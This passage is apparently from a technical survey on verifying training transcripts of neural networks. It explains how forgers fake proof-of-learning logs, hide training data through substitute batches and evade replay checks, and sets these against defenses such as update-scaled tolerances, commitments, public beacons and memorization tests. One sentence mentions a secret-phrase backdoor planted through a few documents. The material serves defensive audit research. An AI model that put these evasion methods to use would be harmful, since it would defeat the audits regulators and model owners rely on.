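A stricter fixed tolerance would not help. For ResNet-20, the stolen weights are about 71 units from a fresh initialization, roughly the distance between two unrelated models. Dividing that distance into 2,000 segments, as in an honest log with k = 39, puts neighboring checkpoints 0.036 apart. Replaying a single honest step already produces an error of about 0.07. A verifier that tightened δ enough to catch the forger would therefore reject honest provers first. The forger also doesn't need to know δ. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues let the verifier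 replay every segment, with δ set to 0.008 of the distance between unrelated models. The forged errors stayed far below this on both datasets.

A verifier could set a minimum learning rate, but it would have to depend on the model and the stage of training, because many honest runs reduce the learning rate to almost nothing towards the end. A forger can also make the updates small in other ways, as the altered images showed.

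Fang and colleagues also attacked the rule of replaying the Q largest movements in each epoch. Their "blindfold top-Q" attack makes sure that these are genuine:

1. The forger places one checkpoint for the start of each epoch on the line between a random start and the stolen weights.
2. From each of these, it trains honestly for Q segments with a very large learning rate, so that the weights move a long way.
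3. It fills the rest of the epoch with small invented movements that lead to the start of the next epoch.

The verifier sorts the segments by size, replays the Q largest, which are genuine, and finds nothing wrong. Fang and colleagues tested this with Q = 5. The verifier found an invalid segment only when it replayed more than five per epoch.

Jia and colleagues mentioned this weakness in 2021. They suggested using a larger Q, adding some random checks, or testing the checkpoints' accuracy, which a very large learning rate would probably ruin. Keeping Q secret would also make the attack harder, but they had proposed that the law might prescribe Q, in which case the forger could look it up.

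Checking some segments is as good as checking all of them only if, whenever any segment is invalid, at least one of the checked segments is too. Fang and colleagues call such a selection representative. The segments with the largest movements are not representative, because the size of one movement is not evidence of whether the others are valid. Finding a small representative selection is an open problem.

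Random selection offers a chance of catching a forgery, not a guarantee. With k = 39 and Q = 1, 90% of the segments in the top-Q forgery are invalid, so replaying one segment at random would have a 90% chance of finding an invalid one. But random selection is weak against the spliced log, which has only one invalid step, so it makes sense to use both random and top-Q selection.

### What the forgeries cost

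Fang and colleagues compare the attacks by counting forward passes per segment, with three for each honest training step.

| Method | Forward passes per segment | With k = 39 | Relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 3k | 117 | 100% |
| Close checkpoints with altered data (Zhang and colleagues) | (43n + 1) × k | 16,809 (n = 10) | 144 times |
| The same, altering all batches of a segment together | 43n + 1 | 431 (n = 10) | 3.7 times |
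| Infinitesimal updates | 1 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Blindfold top-Q | 3kQ/s + 1 | 12.7 (Q = 1, s = 10) | 11% |

Here n is the number of rounds of alteration. Each round requires a gradient, which takes as much computation as three forward passes, and then the derivative of that gradient with respect to the images, which Fang and colleagues estimate at 40 forward passes.

The table compares transcripts of equal length, so the forgeries with altered data appear to take more computation than training. They can take less only by having fewer steps. If each forged step takes 144 times the computation of an honest one, a forged transcript must have fewer than about 540 steps to take less computation than training, and one that short would not pass verification on CIFAR-10. But the times that Zhang and colleagues measured imply that a forged step took only about as long as 20 honest ones (78,000 / 4,000).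 The two teams' figures therefore differ by a factor of seven, and the formula probably overstates the computation the attack took when Zhang and colleagues ran it.

In Fang and colleagues' formula for the top-Q attack, s should be the number of segments per epoch, not the number of training steps as they define it, because their derivation counts Q genuine segments and s − Q invented ones in each epoch. This makes s = 390 / 39 = 10, so the attack takes 12.7 forward passes per segment, or 11% of the computation needed for training. Using s = 390 would give only 1.3 forward passes. The higher figure is expected, since the forger must honestly compute the tenth of the run that the verifier will replay, and the rest takes almost no computation. The attack therefore takes more computation when the verifier replays more of the run. With the released code's defaults, k = 100 and Q = 2, the forger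 would have to do about half the training.

The amount of computation in the infinitesimal update attack does not depend on Q, and the figure of one forward pass is an upper limit. Placing a checkpoint on a line takes about one addition per weight, while a forward pass uses every weight for every item in the batch, which takes far more computation for a language model. Placing 2,000 checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10¹⁴ additions, which one of the GPUs that Meta used could do in two seconds. Writing the 11 petabytes of checkpoints to disk would take far longer.

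### A tolerance that depends on the size of the update

The infinitesimal update attack works because δ stays the same however little the weights move. Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that shrinks with the update:

δ = α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the movement of the weights recorded in the log, g′ is the movement in the verifier's replay, and the bars denote length. With α = 1, the two movements may differ by at most the length of the shorter one.

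In the one-weight forgery, the log shows a movement of 0.01, from 4.00 to 4.01. If the replay moves the weight by only 0.0001, the tolerance is 0.0001 and the error is 0.0099, so the step fails. Making the steps smaller doesn't help, because the tolerance shrinks too. A larger learning rate doesn't help either, because the data determine the direction of the replayed step, which is generally not towards the stolen weights. An honest step from 4 to 5 that the verifier replays as 5.01 passes, because the error is only 0.01 and the tolerance is 1.

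The rule also limits how much the two movements can differ in direction. The two movements and the gap between them form a triangle. With α = 1, the gap is the shortest side, so the angle opposite it, between the two movements, must be less than 60 degrees. With α = 0.5, the angle must be less than about 29 degrees. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a movement unrelated to the logged data will fail.

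In a repeat of the earlier experiments with α = 1, both the infinitesimal updates and the altered images failed. Honest training with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs, so the rule doesn't reject a run merely because it trains slowly.

Fang and colleagues tested this tolerance only against attacks that exploit a loose δ, though they write that it defeats all known attacks. In the top-Q attack, the verifier replays only genuine segments, which pass under any sensible tolerance. To catch that forgery, the verifier must also replay segments that the forger can't predict, and it needs the new tolerance because the invented segments would pass under a fixed one.

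They also do not claim that the rule is optimal. They prove that for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it, and for any share of forged steps it is willing to let through, there is a largest tolerance that stays within that limit. These requirements can conflict: if honest steps need a tolerance of 0.07 and too many forgeries pass above 0.05, no setting satisfies both. The proofs show that these tolerances exist but not how to calculate them. To calculate them, the verifier would need to know how the noise behaves at each step, which depends on the hardware, the software and the current weights. It would also need to assume something about how forged updates are distributed, and a forger who knows the assumption can violate it.

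With α = 1, the log may still deviate from the replay by almost the full length of the update. A forger could do some real training in every segment and add a push of nearly the same size towards the stolen weights, hoping to reach them in far fewer segments than honest training needs. The published experiments don't test this attack, so it is hard to say whether it would work. SciCheck also measures errors relative to how far the weights move, and it accepted a segment that a forger had only partly computed. A smaller α would allow less deviation, but noise in honest training builds up over long segments and limits how small α can be.

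### A valid path to stolen weights

A verifier that could replay every step on perfectly repeatable hardware, with no tolerance for error, would catch every forgery described so far. But it would still accept a run that starts from genuinely random weights and arrives at the stolen ones, even if a forger had found that run with little computation. Jia and colleagues call this a stochastic spoof. It would cast doubt on the training data as well as the ownership because, as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out, the model would appear both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples.

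In the one-weight example, a single well-chosen batch can move the weight from any starting value to any target, so many valid paths take little compute. If such paths are hard to find for neural networks, the difficulty must come from something about those networks rather than from gradient descent in general.

The forger can't count on training to end near the stolen weights by chance, so it has to use its knowledge of those weights to steer the training. Fang and colleagues found that independently trained ResNet-20 networks end up about 71 units apart, a distance that hardly varied across 30 measurements. A network's weight vector is only about 55.5 units long, so the networks ended up nowhere near each other.

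A forger could try to steer training toward the stolen weights by choosing the order of the data. Fang and colleagues tested this by training a network for one step on a single image and checking whether it moved closer to those weights. They repeated the test for every image in the training set, with a new network and with one that had already trained for 200 epochs. No image moved either network closer. Since the update from a batch is the average of the updates from its images, they concluded that reordering the data is unlikely to work.

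This is good evidence for small steps but weaker for large ones. For example, the stolen weights might be 10 units east of the network's current weights. One image moves the network 1 unit east and 5 north, and another moves it 1 unit east and 5 south. Either move alone increases the distance to 10.3, but a batch with both images moves the network straight east and reduces the distance to 9. Testing single images would miss this batch unless the learning rate was so small that the sideways movement didn't matter.

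The forger could also invent data. Fang and colleagues alternated between adjusting artificial images so that training on them would lead towards the stolen weights, and training the network on those images in the ordinary way. These goals conflicted, so when the distance to the stolen weights fell, the ordinary training loss tended to rise, and vice versa.

In the last attack, the forger controlled the optimizer, which the protocol doesn't allow. The forger trained normally for a few steps, then combined the recorded updates in whatever proportions brought the network closest to the stolen weights, doing this ten times per epoch. This time the distance fell steadily. But after 200 epochs, when the forger had used as much compute as honest training would take, the network was still far from the stolen weights.

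These failures don't show that finding a valid path must take as much computation as training, and Fang and colleagues explain why nobody can prove that yet. The loss of a neural network has many minima, which are sets of weights that no small change would improve, and many paths lead to each. A proof would have to show that knowing one minimum doesn't help anyone reach it from a new random start, and nobody understands the training of deep networks well enough to show this. Fang and colleagues compare the problem to knowledge transfer, in which a new network learns from an existing one. Current methods reproduce the existing network's behavior on typical inputs, whereas a forger has to reproduce every weight. A better transfer method or a new optimizer might therefore make the forgery possible, even if it was developed for another purpose.

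What they can prove is that a cheap forger would behave unusually. Call a method c-cheap if its average cost is less than a fraction c of the average cost of honest training, E. If the cost of honest training varies with variance Var, then an honest run is itself that cheap with a probability of at most

P = Var / ((1 − c)² × E²)

Suppose the compute used by honest runs has a standard deviation of 5% of the average, and the forger uses a tenth of the average. Then P = (0.05 / 0.9)² ≈ 0.003. Honest training would produce a transcript with that little compute at most about three times in a thousand, and someone repeating honest runs would need at least 355 for a two-in-three chance of getting one. A method that regularly produces such transcripts must therefore concentrate on paths that honest training rarely takes. Fang and colleagues suggest that a verifier might one day use this to recognize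 forgeries, but they offer no test for doing so.

They recommend relying more on commitments in the meantime. A forger who must commit to all its data before submitting the transcript has less freedom to adjust the data to fit the weights afterwards.

### Later attacks and defenses

The flaw outlived the paper that exposed it. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, describe the attack with near-zero learning rates and write that nobody had yet fixed protocols that rely on replay. They also revive the idea of a loss function with an extra term that pulls the network towards the stolen weights:

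L′ = L(batch i) + α × distance(W_i, stolen weights)

Here α sets the strength of the pull, and a larger α means the forger needs fewer epochs. Jia and colleagues had ruled out this attack because the added term would be visible in the log. Chang and colleagues reply that a prover may hand over its training code as a finished program that is hard to inspect. The forger really did run that program, so every replay matches, and a stricter tolerance would not catch the forgery. The verifier could insist on a readable description and write its own version, but Chang and colleagues consider this too much work in practice. If they are right, the verifier needs a short list of approved training programs.

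Chang and colleagues also try to formalize the subject, but their analysis assumes an answer to the hardest question. They assume that no training method reaches the stolen weights with less computation than honest training unless the target is built into the method. They also assume that finding data to produce a given update takes more computation than computing the update. These assumptions are plausible, but they exclude by definition a valid path to the weights that takes less computation than honest training. Their defense looks for signs of forgery in the training data that a transcript implies.

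*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports a success rate of zero for stochastic and structurally correct spoofs when the verifier replayed 50 of 1,000 epochs, at 6.1% of the cost of training. Only provers who trained honestly for part of the run sometimes escaped detection. The zero success rate is limited evidence of security because those spoofs spoiled every stage of the run, so checking any one stage would reveal them. *PoLO* (2025) replaces replay with watermarks, partly because forgers can invent checkpoints. The prover embeds a chain of these hidden ownership marks in the weights during training, and the verifier checks for them.

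Recent defenses for language models mostly concern outsourced training, where some of these forgeries are harder. In the protocol by Su and colleagues, the task fixes the optimizer, the loss, the order of the batches and the random seeds, so a dishonest worker can't declare a learning rate of nearly zero. The protocol also compares gradients, which reveal errors that a tiny learning rate would hide in the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks the fine-tuning of language models (further training of an existing model). The worker registers the checking rules in advance and seals its records before the auditor draws the steps to replay. The auditor restores the complete training state, including the optimizer's memory, and compares it after every step, so a forger would have to invent a consistent optimizer state as well as the weights.

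*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a method for verifying whole training runs, tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. A program on the trainer's machine records a fingerprint of the weights after every update by projecting them onto a fixed set of directions and hashing the result. While training continues, it also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. These replays use the same compiled program as the training and are meant to be exact, which removes the tolerance that earlier forgeries exploited. Training the 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer with this method.

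Liu and Sharma also tested whether an attacker could evade the fingerprint. After an honest run, the attacker altered a 100-million-parameter model to change its output on chosen texts, while trying to keep its fingerprint and its behavior on the training data the same. In one version, the attacker used only changes in directions that the fingerprint doesn't measure. The check still detected every altered model they report. In exact arithmetic, changes in those directions would leave the fingerprint the same, which suggests that rounding errors made them detectable. A more careful attacker might be able to correct for these errors.

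The guarantee Liu and Sharma prove depends on the number of invalid updates, so it should be weakest against a forger who needs only one large invalid update. In practice it also depends on the recording program. They disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer can't imitate or modify it, although the trainer controls the machine it runs on. A trainer who did imitate or modify the program could sign any transcript without solving any problem in learning theory.

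## Can the data in a training transcript be falsified?

The forgers in the previous section had stolen a model and had to invent its training history. A developer who wants to hide which data it used already has a real history and only needs to change the data listed in it. In data forging, the developer hides a batch by replacing it in the transcript with a different one that gives nearly the same update. The checkpoints are unchanged, and a replay with the new batch still ends close to the next checkpoint.

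Suppose each batch in the one-weight example holds two numbers, and the weight moves halfway towards their average. A developer who trains on 7 and 9 moves the weight from 0 to 4. If the 7 came from someone who never agreed to its use, the developer can log 6 and 10 instead. These also average 8, so the replay gives exactly 4, and a verifier would not detect the change even with a tolerance of zero. In a network, a substitute batch has to give the right average for every weight at once, which is much harder.

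### Replacing batches after training

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) described data forging in a study of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their data, and the most thorough way to comply is to retrain the model without it. Because retraining is expensive, a company might keep the old model, claim to have retrained it, and submit as evidence a transcript in which the deleted data never appears.

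To make such a transcript, the forger changes only the batches that contain the disputed example. For each one, it looks for a substitute batch x′ that satisfies

distance(W_{i+1}, g(W_i, x′)) ≤ δ

where g(W_i, x′) is the result of training on x′ for one step from the weights W_i. The 2021 security argument relied on a thief being unable to guess the path of a run. It offers no protection here, because the developer has the whole path on file.

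Substitutes exist because the update from a batch is the average of the updates from its examples, and large random samples have similar averages. Let σ² be the total variance of the updates from single examples. For a random batch of b examples, Chebyshev's inequality then gives

Pr[distance from the mean update ≥ ε] ≤ σ² / (b × ε²)

When the batch size b is very large, every batch gives almost the same update, so any batch can replace any other. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that forging is possible for any tolerance above zero, if the developer can choose the batch size and collect as much data as it likes. The developer can then find a substitute dataset that shares no examples with the original.

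However, the batches may have to be enormous. If σ were 0.01, the inequality could not guarantee an error below about 0.0003 for batches of 1,000 examples, and guaranteeing an error of 10⁻⁸ would take more than a trillion examples per batch. The theorem therefore does not show how well forging works at ordinary batch sizes.

Thudi and colleagues tested this with LeNet-5 on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. Their method is a simple search:

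1. Draw a number of random batches from the data that remains after removing the disputed image.
2. Compute the update that each batch would give.
3. Log the batch whose update comes closest to the real one.

With 1,000 images per batch, the error was about 10⁻⁶ across 100 trials that used different images and stages of training. Larger batches reduced the error by several orders of magnitude, while swapping single images within the best batch helped only slightly. In another test, the forger could use only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, but the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. This suggests a developer could deny having used most of its data if the verifier accepted errors of that size.

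### Denying that an example was in the data

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies the method to a different dispute. A membership inference test estimates whether a particular example was in a model's training data, often by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Someone who suspects a company of using private records could take the result to court. Kong and colleagues show how the company could respond with a "proof of repudiation", a forged transcript that omits the example.

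A forged transcript can be useful even if it shows only a possible training history. Kong and colleagues argue that an accuser has to prove that a company trained on particular data, so it may be enough for the company to show that the same model could have come from other data. A developer who must prove compliance to a regulator is in a weaker position, because showing a possible history would not be enough.

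The experiments used LeNet-5 on MNIST and two larger networks, with 1.49 and 5.75 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Each run used batches of 100 images for 20 epochs, and the forger tried 200 candidates for each substitute. A run on MNIST takes 12,000 steps, and each image is used in 20 of them. Finding the substitutes for one image takes 20 × 200 = 4,000 gradient computations, a third of what the training took. For a language model trained for a million steps that uses each document once, the same search would take only 200 gradient computations.

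Kong and colleagues also wanted to prepare denials for every image in advance, which would take a great deal of work if they handled each image separately. They reduced the work by reusing substitute batches and by making a single transcript that omits several images. By their formulas, these methods reduce the work for 50,000 images by a factor of about 1,700.

To judge the forgeries, they trained a second model on the substitute batches and applied five membership tests to both models. They counted a denial as valid if the tests gave the same results for both. By this measure, they could deny training on at least 98.8% of the MNIST images and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. But this is weak evidence that the transcripts would pass a careful replay, because membership tests can give the same results for two models whose weights differ by more than hardware noise.

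The substitute batches used the images about as evenly as honest training would, so the verifier could not spot the forgery by counting how often each image appears. But the forged dataset is smaller than the original, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows the original size could reject it. Committing to the dataset early would therefore help.

The method also fails for unusual examples. In logistic regression, a model with a single layer, the gradient for an example is the example multiplied by the prediction error. If the disputed example has a feature that no other example has, no other example can give the same gradient. Kong and colleagues prove this for batches of one and expect outliers to cause the same difficulty in larger networks. A developer might therefore find it harder to hide specialized material, such as virology papers in a general collection of text,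 unless it had similar material to log instead.

### Forged updates and hardware noise

A forgery escapes detection only if its error is small enough to pass for hardware noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured both in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four networks, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text, and saved a checkpoint after every step. To measure the noise, they replayed the steps ten times and recorded the largest errors. They then ran the published forging attacks on the same transcripts.

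In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (float32), no replay on the original type of GPU produced an error above about 10⁻⁶. For LeNet-5 the largest errors were only about 10⁻⁸, so the forged updates of Thudi and colleagues, with errors of about 10⁻⁶, would stand out. But developers often speed up training with shorter number formats, which produce more noise. The table compares float32 with two 16-bit formats. It gives each forging error as a multiple of the largest honest replay error for the same network and format.

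| Number format | Largest honest replay error for LeNet-5 | Forging error, whole batch replaced | Forging error, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | About 10⁻⁸ (batches of 100) | At least 10,000 times the noise | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| float16 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | At least 10,000 times | Varies widely |
| bfloat16 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | About 100 times | From about 1 to 10 times (batches of 100) |

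Replacing a whole batch is clearly detectable in every format. Replacing one example is easier to hide because the rest of the batch stays the same and dominates the average. It is easiest when the model already predicts the example well, since the example then contributes little to the update and another well-predicted example can take its place. Early in training, the model predicts most examples badly, so good substitutes are rare. In a run with many epochs, the forger has to replace the example in every epoch, including the early ones.

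Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect the existing attacks. This conclusion is least secure for large language models. Developers commonly train them in bfloat16, the format in which single forged examples came closest to the noise. A language model may also see a document only once, perhaps late in training, so the forger may need only one substitute. But nobody in these experiments forged data for a model nearly that large.

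The replay error also depends on the verifier's hardware. When Suliman and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on one type of GPU and replayed the steps on another, the largest error rose from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. They then turned off auto-tuning, a feature that picks the fastest way to do each calculation, which can change the order of additions. Replays on the same type of GPU now matched exactly, but replays on the other type differed by about 10⁻⁶. A verifier that calibrated its tolerance only on its own GPUs could therefore reject an honest developer. If it raised the tolerance to 10⁻⁶, it would accept forgeries as good as those of Thudi and colleagues.

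Exact replay, where the verifier uses the same hardware and software and accepts no error, would expose every forged batch in these experiments, but only in the steps that the verifier replays. If a document appears in one step of the run and the verifier replays a random tenth of the steps, the verifier will miss the forgery nine times out of ten.

### Substitutes that match exactly

A forger could pass even an exact replay by substituting a batch that produces an identical update. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which this is impossible, and a verifier can check them for a particular checkpoint.

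The gradient for each example is a list of numbers, one per weight, and the gradient for a batch is the average of these lists. If the lists are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, two different batches can't have the same gradient. Linear independence requires at least as many weights as examples to choose from.

Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, reports that all 55 checkpoints tested, from LeNet-5 and two larger image classifiers, were unforgeable when the calculations used 26-bit precision. The earlier method would have classed such checkpoints as forgeable because it accepts updates that are only approximately equal.

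Baluta argues that even small differences matter because they grow during training. Adding the same numbers in a different order caused errors of about 10⁻¹⁴, and the resulting models diverged within five epochs. A developer who continued training from a forged update would therefore end up with a different model. But a replay restarts from a logged checkpoint in each segment, so the verifier would see this divergence only if the segments were long. Noise from honest training also grows in long segments, and the verifier would have to distinguish it from the effects of forgery.

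These results concern substitutes from the developer's existing data. A developer could also invent new examples, and Suliman and colleagues examined this possibility for fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from all neurons in the layer before. With one example per batch and ordinary class labels, they prove that no other example gives the same gradient. With larger batches, there are infinitely many exact substitutes if

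d × b > h × (d + b)

where d is the number of input values per example, b the batch size and h the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. The left side counts the values that the forger can change. The right side counts the constraints on those changes: h × b of them keep the inputs to the hidden neurons the same, and h × d keep the gradients of the first layer's weights the same. If there are more values than constraints, some freedom is left over.

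An MNIST image has 784 pixels. For a batch of 32 images and 8 hidden neurons, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so exact substitutes exist. With 100 hidden neurons, the batch would need at least 115 images.

These substitutes are mathematical solutions, but they may not be valid images. A real pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, whereas the solutions can contain fractions, negative numbers or values that are too large. A verifier would reject such images at once. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient method for finding a solution that consists of valid images. They suspect that no such method exists but have not proved it. Text should be even harder to adjust this way, because it consists of words from a fixed vocabulary and a forger can't change a word by a tiny amount.

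The verifier can also limit the choice of invented data by lowering the tolerance. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives bounds on the volume of the set of substitute data that produce an update within a given distance of the original. This volume shrinks quickly as the tolerance falls.

An identical copy of a training example is an exact substitute that is easy to find. Two identical examples have identical gradients, so, as Thudi and colleagues point out, no replay can show which one the developer used. A developer who trained on a pirated copy of a book could log a licensed copy of the same text. This matters for copyright and consent, but less for rules about dangerous content, since the content is the same.

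### Fixing the data order in advance

A forger must know which update to imitate before it can find a substitute batch. If the developer has to commit to all batches before training, it doesn't yet know the updates, so it can't search for substitutes. Commitments therefore protect against data forging better than against invented checkpoints, but only if the verifier can be sure that training had not already happened. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer who isn't allowed to change an old log can produce a new one. It could train in secret, forge the batches, commit to the forged list and then pretend to start the run.

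The verifier can make this harder by taking the choice of batches away from the developer. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving that a company has deleted data from a model, selects batches with a verifiable random function, a cryptographic tool that produces unpredictable numbers and a proof that they are correct. The developer then can't pick a batch because it gives the desired update. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi and colleagues similarly have the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training.

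Random selection doesn't prevent all substitutions. A forger can keep the random batch and replace only the disputed example with its closest neighbor in the same class. If the neighbor has practically the same gradient, the replacement works in any batch. *zkUnlearner* therefore also flags pairs of suspiciously similar examples. This check could raise many false alarms in a large collection of web pages, where near-copies are common for innocent reasons.

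### Testing checkpoints for traces of the data

A verifier can also test whether a checkpoint shows signs of training on the data the developer says it used. Choi and colleagues use the term "proof-of-training-data" for any protocol that establishes which data produced a set of weights. Their main test relies on the fact that language models briefly memorize recent training data. Just after a model trains on a text, its loss on that text is slightly lower than on similar text it has never seen, and the difference shrinks as the model trains on other data.

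The verifier needs some held-out data, which comes from the same source but was not part of the training. For a text d and weights W, it calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

and then the change in this value over the segment that ends at checkpoint i:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

Comparing d with held-out data controls for the model's general improvement during the segment, and comparing two checkpoints controls for some texts being easier to predict than others.

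For example, suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.15 during a segment, and the loss on a declared text falls from 3.00 to 2.85. M then rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so Δ is 0.10. If the model had not trained on the text, its loss on that text would probably have fallen only to about 2.95, and Δ would be close to zero.

In an honest transcript, the data from each segment should have its highest Δ at the checkpoint that ends the segment. If the developer declares the right data in the wrong order, the peaks appear at the wrong checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found the expected pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model they trained themselves. They also found it in models of up to a billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the exact order of the training data.

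The test takes little computation because the verifier needs only losses, not gradients. Calculating the loss takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations per token, compared with 6N for training. If the verifier samples 1% of the declared data and tests each sample at two checkpoints, it uses 0.04N operations per token of the run, or about 0.7% of the training compute, plus a little for the held-out data. The verifier can therefore test every segment, including those it will never replay.

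#### Data that the developer left out

A developer may claim to have trained on data that it never used, for example to exaggerate the size of the run or to hide that it skipped some required safety data. The model should then treat the unused data like held-out data, and the verifier can estimate how much of it there might be. First it finds the value of Δ that 10% of the held-out texts fall below. If a share s of the declared data went unused, about 10% of that share should also fall below this value, so

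0.10 × s ≤ share of declared data below the value

If only 2% of the declared texts fall below it, at most about 20% of the declared data went unused. This limit is an estimate because it relies on the assumption that the unused texts resemble the held-out ones, which they might not if the developer left out only texts with some unusual property.

#### Spliced runs and invented checkpoints

Most segments of a spliced transcript pass the memorization test if the transcript lists the real data for both parts. The verifier can still find the jump in the weights where the two runs meet and replay that segment.

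A forger could hide the jump by inserting checkpoints that lead gradually from one run to the other. The forger would have to declare training data for each of these checkpoints, but they would show little or no memorization of that data because they were made by averaging weights, not by training on it. The two checks therefore complement each other, since one limits the distance between checkpoints and the other requires each checkpoint to reflect the data declared for it.

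Choi and colleagues report that their methods together caught all attacks known at the time from the research on proof-of-learning. However, a forger who knows about the memorization test could train on secret data for most of a segment and then briefly on the declared data, so that the checkpoint shows the expected traces. The memorization test alone might miss this, but a replay of the segment should expose it, because the secret training also changed the weights.

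#### Data that the developer added

Undeclared additions are harder to detect because the verifier can test only texts it has. If it has a copy of a dataset it suspects the developer used, it can test every checkpoint for a rise in Δ on that dataset. Otherwise it has to rely on replay. Training on a large amount of secret data would move the weights far from those the declared data would produce, so any affected segment that the verifier replays should fail.

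A developer can hide a small addition in two ways. They can put it all in one segment and hope the verifier doesn't choose that segment, or spread it so thinly that each segment's error stays below the tolerance. In the one-weight example with δ = 0.02, secret data that moves the weight by an extra 0.01 per segment would pass every replay, yet after 100 segments it could have moved the weight by 1. Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that depends on the size of the update, which would limit this but not rule it out.

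Adding a few documents to a dataset can have a large effect, such as teaching a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret phrase. The methods of Choi and colleagues are therefore better for checking the broad composition of a dataset than for ruling out a few dangerous documents.

### Working out the data from the checkpoints

Some schemes for proving ownership require no training data. The verifier tests whether the checkpoints have statistical properties typical of honest training. This protects private data, but a forger who knows the list of properties can construct checkpoints that have them. Chang and colleagues, in the study of ownership proofs introduced in the previous section, note that such criteria came from intuition or observation, and that simple attacks soon broke schemes that had appeared secure.

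They looked instead for a difference that would follow from how a forger works. In their setting, a thief with the stolen weights competes with the true owner, and each submits a training record. Real training data determined the direction of the owner's path, so that path should contain information about the data. The thief's path had to end at the stolen weights, so those weights determined its direction.

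To extract this information, the verifier uses trajectory matching, a technique that researchers developed for compressing datasets. It starts with artificial data, trains on it from one of the logged checkpoints, and measures how far the result is from a later checkpoint. It then adjusts the data to reduce

distance(result of training on artificial data, later checkpoint) / distance(earlier checkpoint, later checkpoint)

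A value of 0 means the artificial data leads exactly to the later checkpoint, and a value of 1 means the result is as far from that checkpoint as the starting point was. After many adjustments, the verifier has data that would explain the logged path and can compare this data with real examples.

When a model has a single weight, the verifier can calculate the data from the logged weights. Under the ordinary rule, each step moves the weight halfway to the batch's value, so the honest run from 0 to 4 to 5 implies batches of 8 and 6. The infinitesimal update attack logged 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 5, which implies batches of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on, rising steadily to 5.01. If the real data consists of numbers between 6 and 8 in no particular order, the verifier can easily tell that the honest record is more plausible. This check doesn't rely on the data or learning rate that the forger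 declared.

In experiments, the scheme by Chang and colleagues resisted the attacks that had broken earlier ownership proofs, but its theoretical support depends on the researchers' assumptions about what a forger can do.

The scheme is also easier to apply to a dispute than to an inspection. When two parties claim the same model, the verifier only has to decide which transcript implies the more realistic data. A regulator normally has one transcript and no rival to compare it with, so it would need a fixed standard for how realistic the data must look. Even then, it would learn little about whether a developer who did train the model had left a small dataset out of the transcript. That developer's checkpoints come from real training, so the data the verifier reconstructs from them would look realistic whether or not the declared list was complete.

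## How many steps must a verifier re-run?

A replay can expose a false segment only if the verifier chooses that segment. If many segments are false, about a hundred random replays will almost certainly find one, however long the run was. If only one is false, the verifier has to replay nearly the whole run to be confident of finding it. One false segment can be enough to give a model a false training history.

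### Drawing the segments after the commitment

Choosing segments at random protects the verifier only if the prover can't learn or influence the choice before fixing the transcript. Protocols therefore use commit-then-challenge. The prover first publishes a commitment to the whole transcript, usually a Merkle root over its checkpoints. The verifier then randomly selects the segments to check. The prover hands over those segments, and the verifier confirms that they belong to the committed transcript and replays them.

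Suppose the transcript has 2,000 segments and the verifier will replay 100. A prover who knew those 100 in advance could train honestly for them and invent the other 1,900, using a twentieth of the compute that full training requires. The attack on top-Q selection worked the same way, because the forger could use a public rule to predict which segments the verifier would choose.

A prover might also influence the draw. If a protocol derives the list of segments by hashing the commitment alone, the prover can change a meaningless byte in the transcript, compute the new commitment and get a different random-looking list. If 100 of the 2,000 segments are false, a random list of 100 misses them all about once in 190 draws. Each attempt takes only a few hashes, so the prover can keep trying commitments until it finds one whose list contains no false segments.

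*ReplayAudit* prevents this with outside randomness. After the auditor acknowledges the sealed records, the protocol takes the next value from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals, and hashes it with the commitment to decide which steps to check. Su and colleagues do the same with a beacon or a later blockchain block. The auditor must accept only one seal per run, because otherwise the prover could seal several transcripts and pick the one most likely to pass after the random number appears.

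The prover can also publish a dated hash of each checkpoint as soon as it saves it. Most known forgeries start from finished weights and construct a path that leads to them, so the forger must have the finished weights before it can publish hashes of the invented checkpoints. A thief who steals a model after its release is then too late to give it a history from before the release. A developer with a secret model could still do so, but would have to finish training it first and then publish hashes on a believable schedule for as long as a real run would take. The dates are not evidence that the prover did any training, since anyone can wait an hour and publish another hash.

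Early commitments also let the verifier choose segments to re-run while training continues, as SciCheck does to save storage. The verifier can decide independently for each segment whether to check it, with the same probability every time, so that the prover cannot use earlier choices to predict later ones or tell when the checking is over.

### The chance of catching a false transcript

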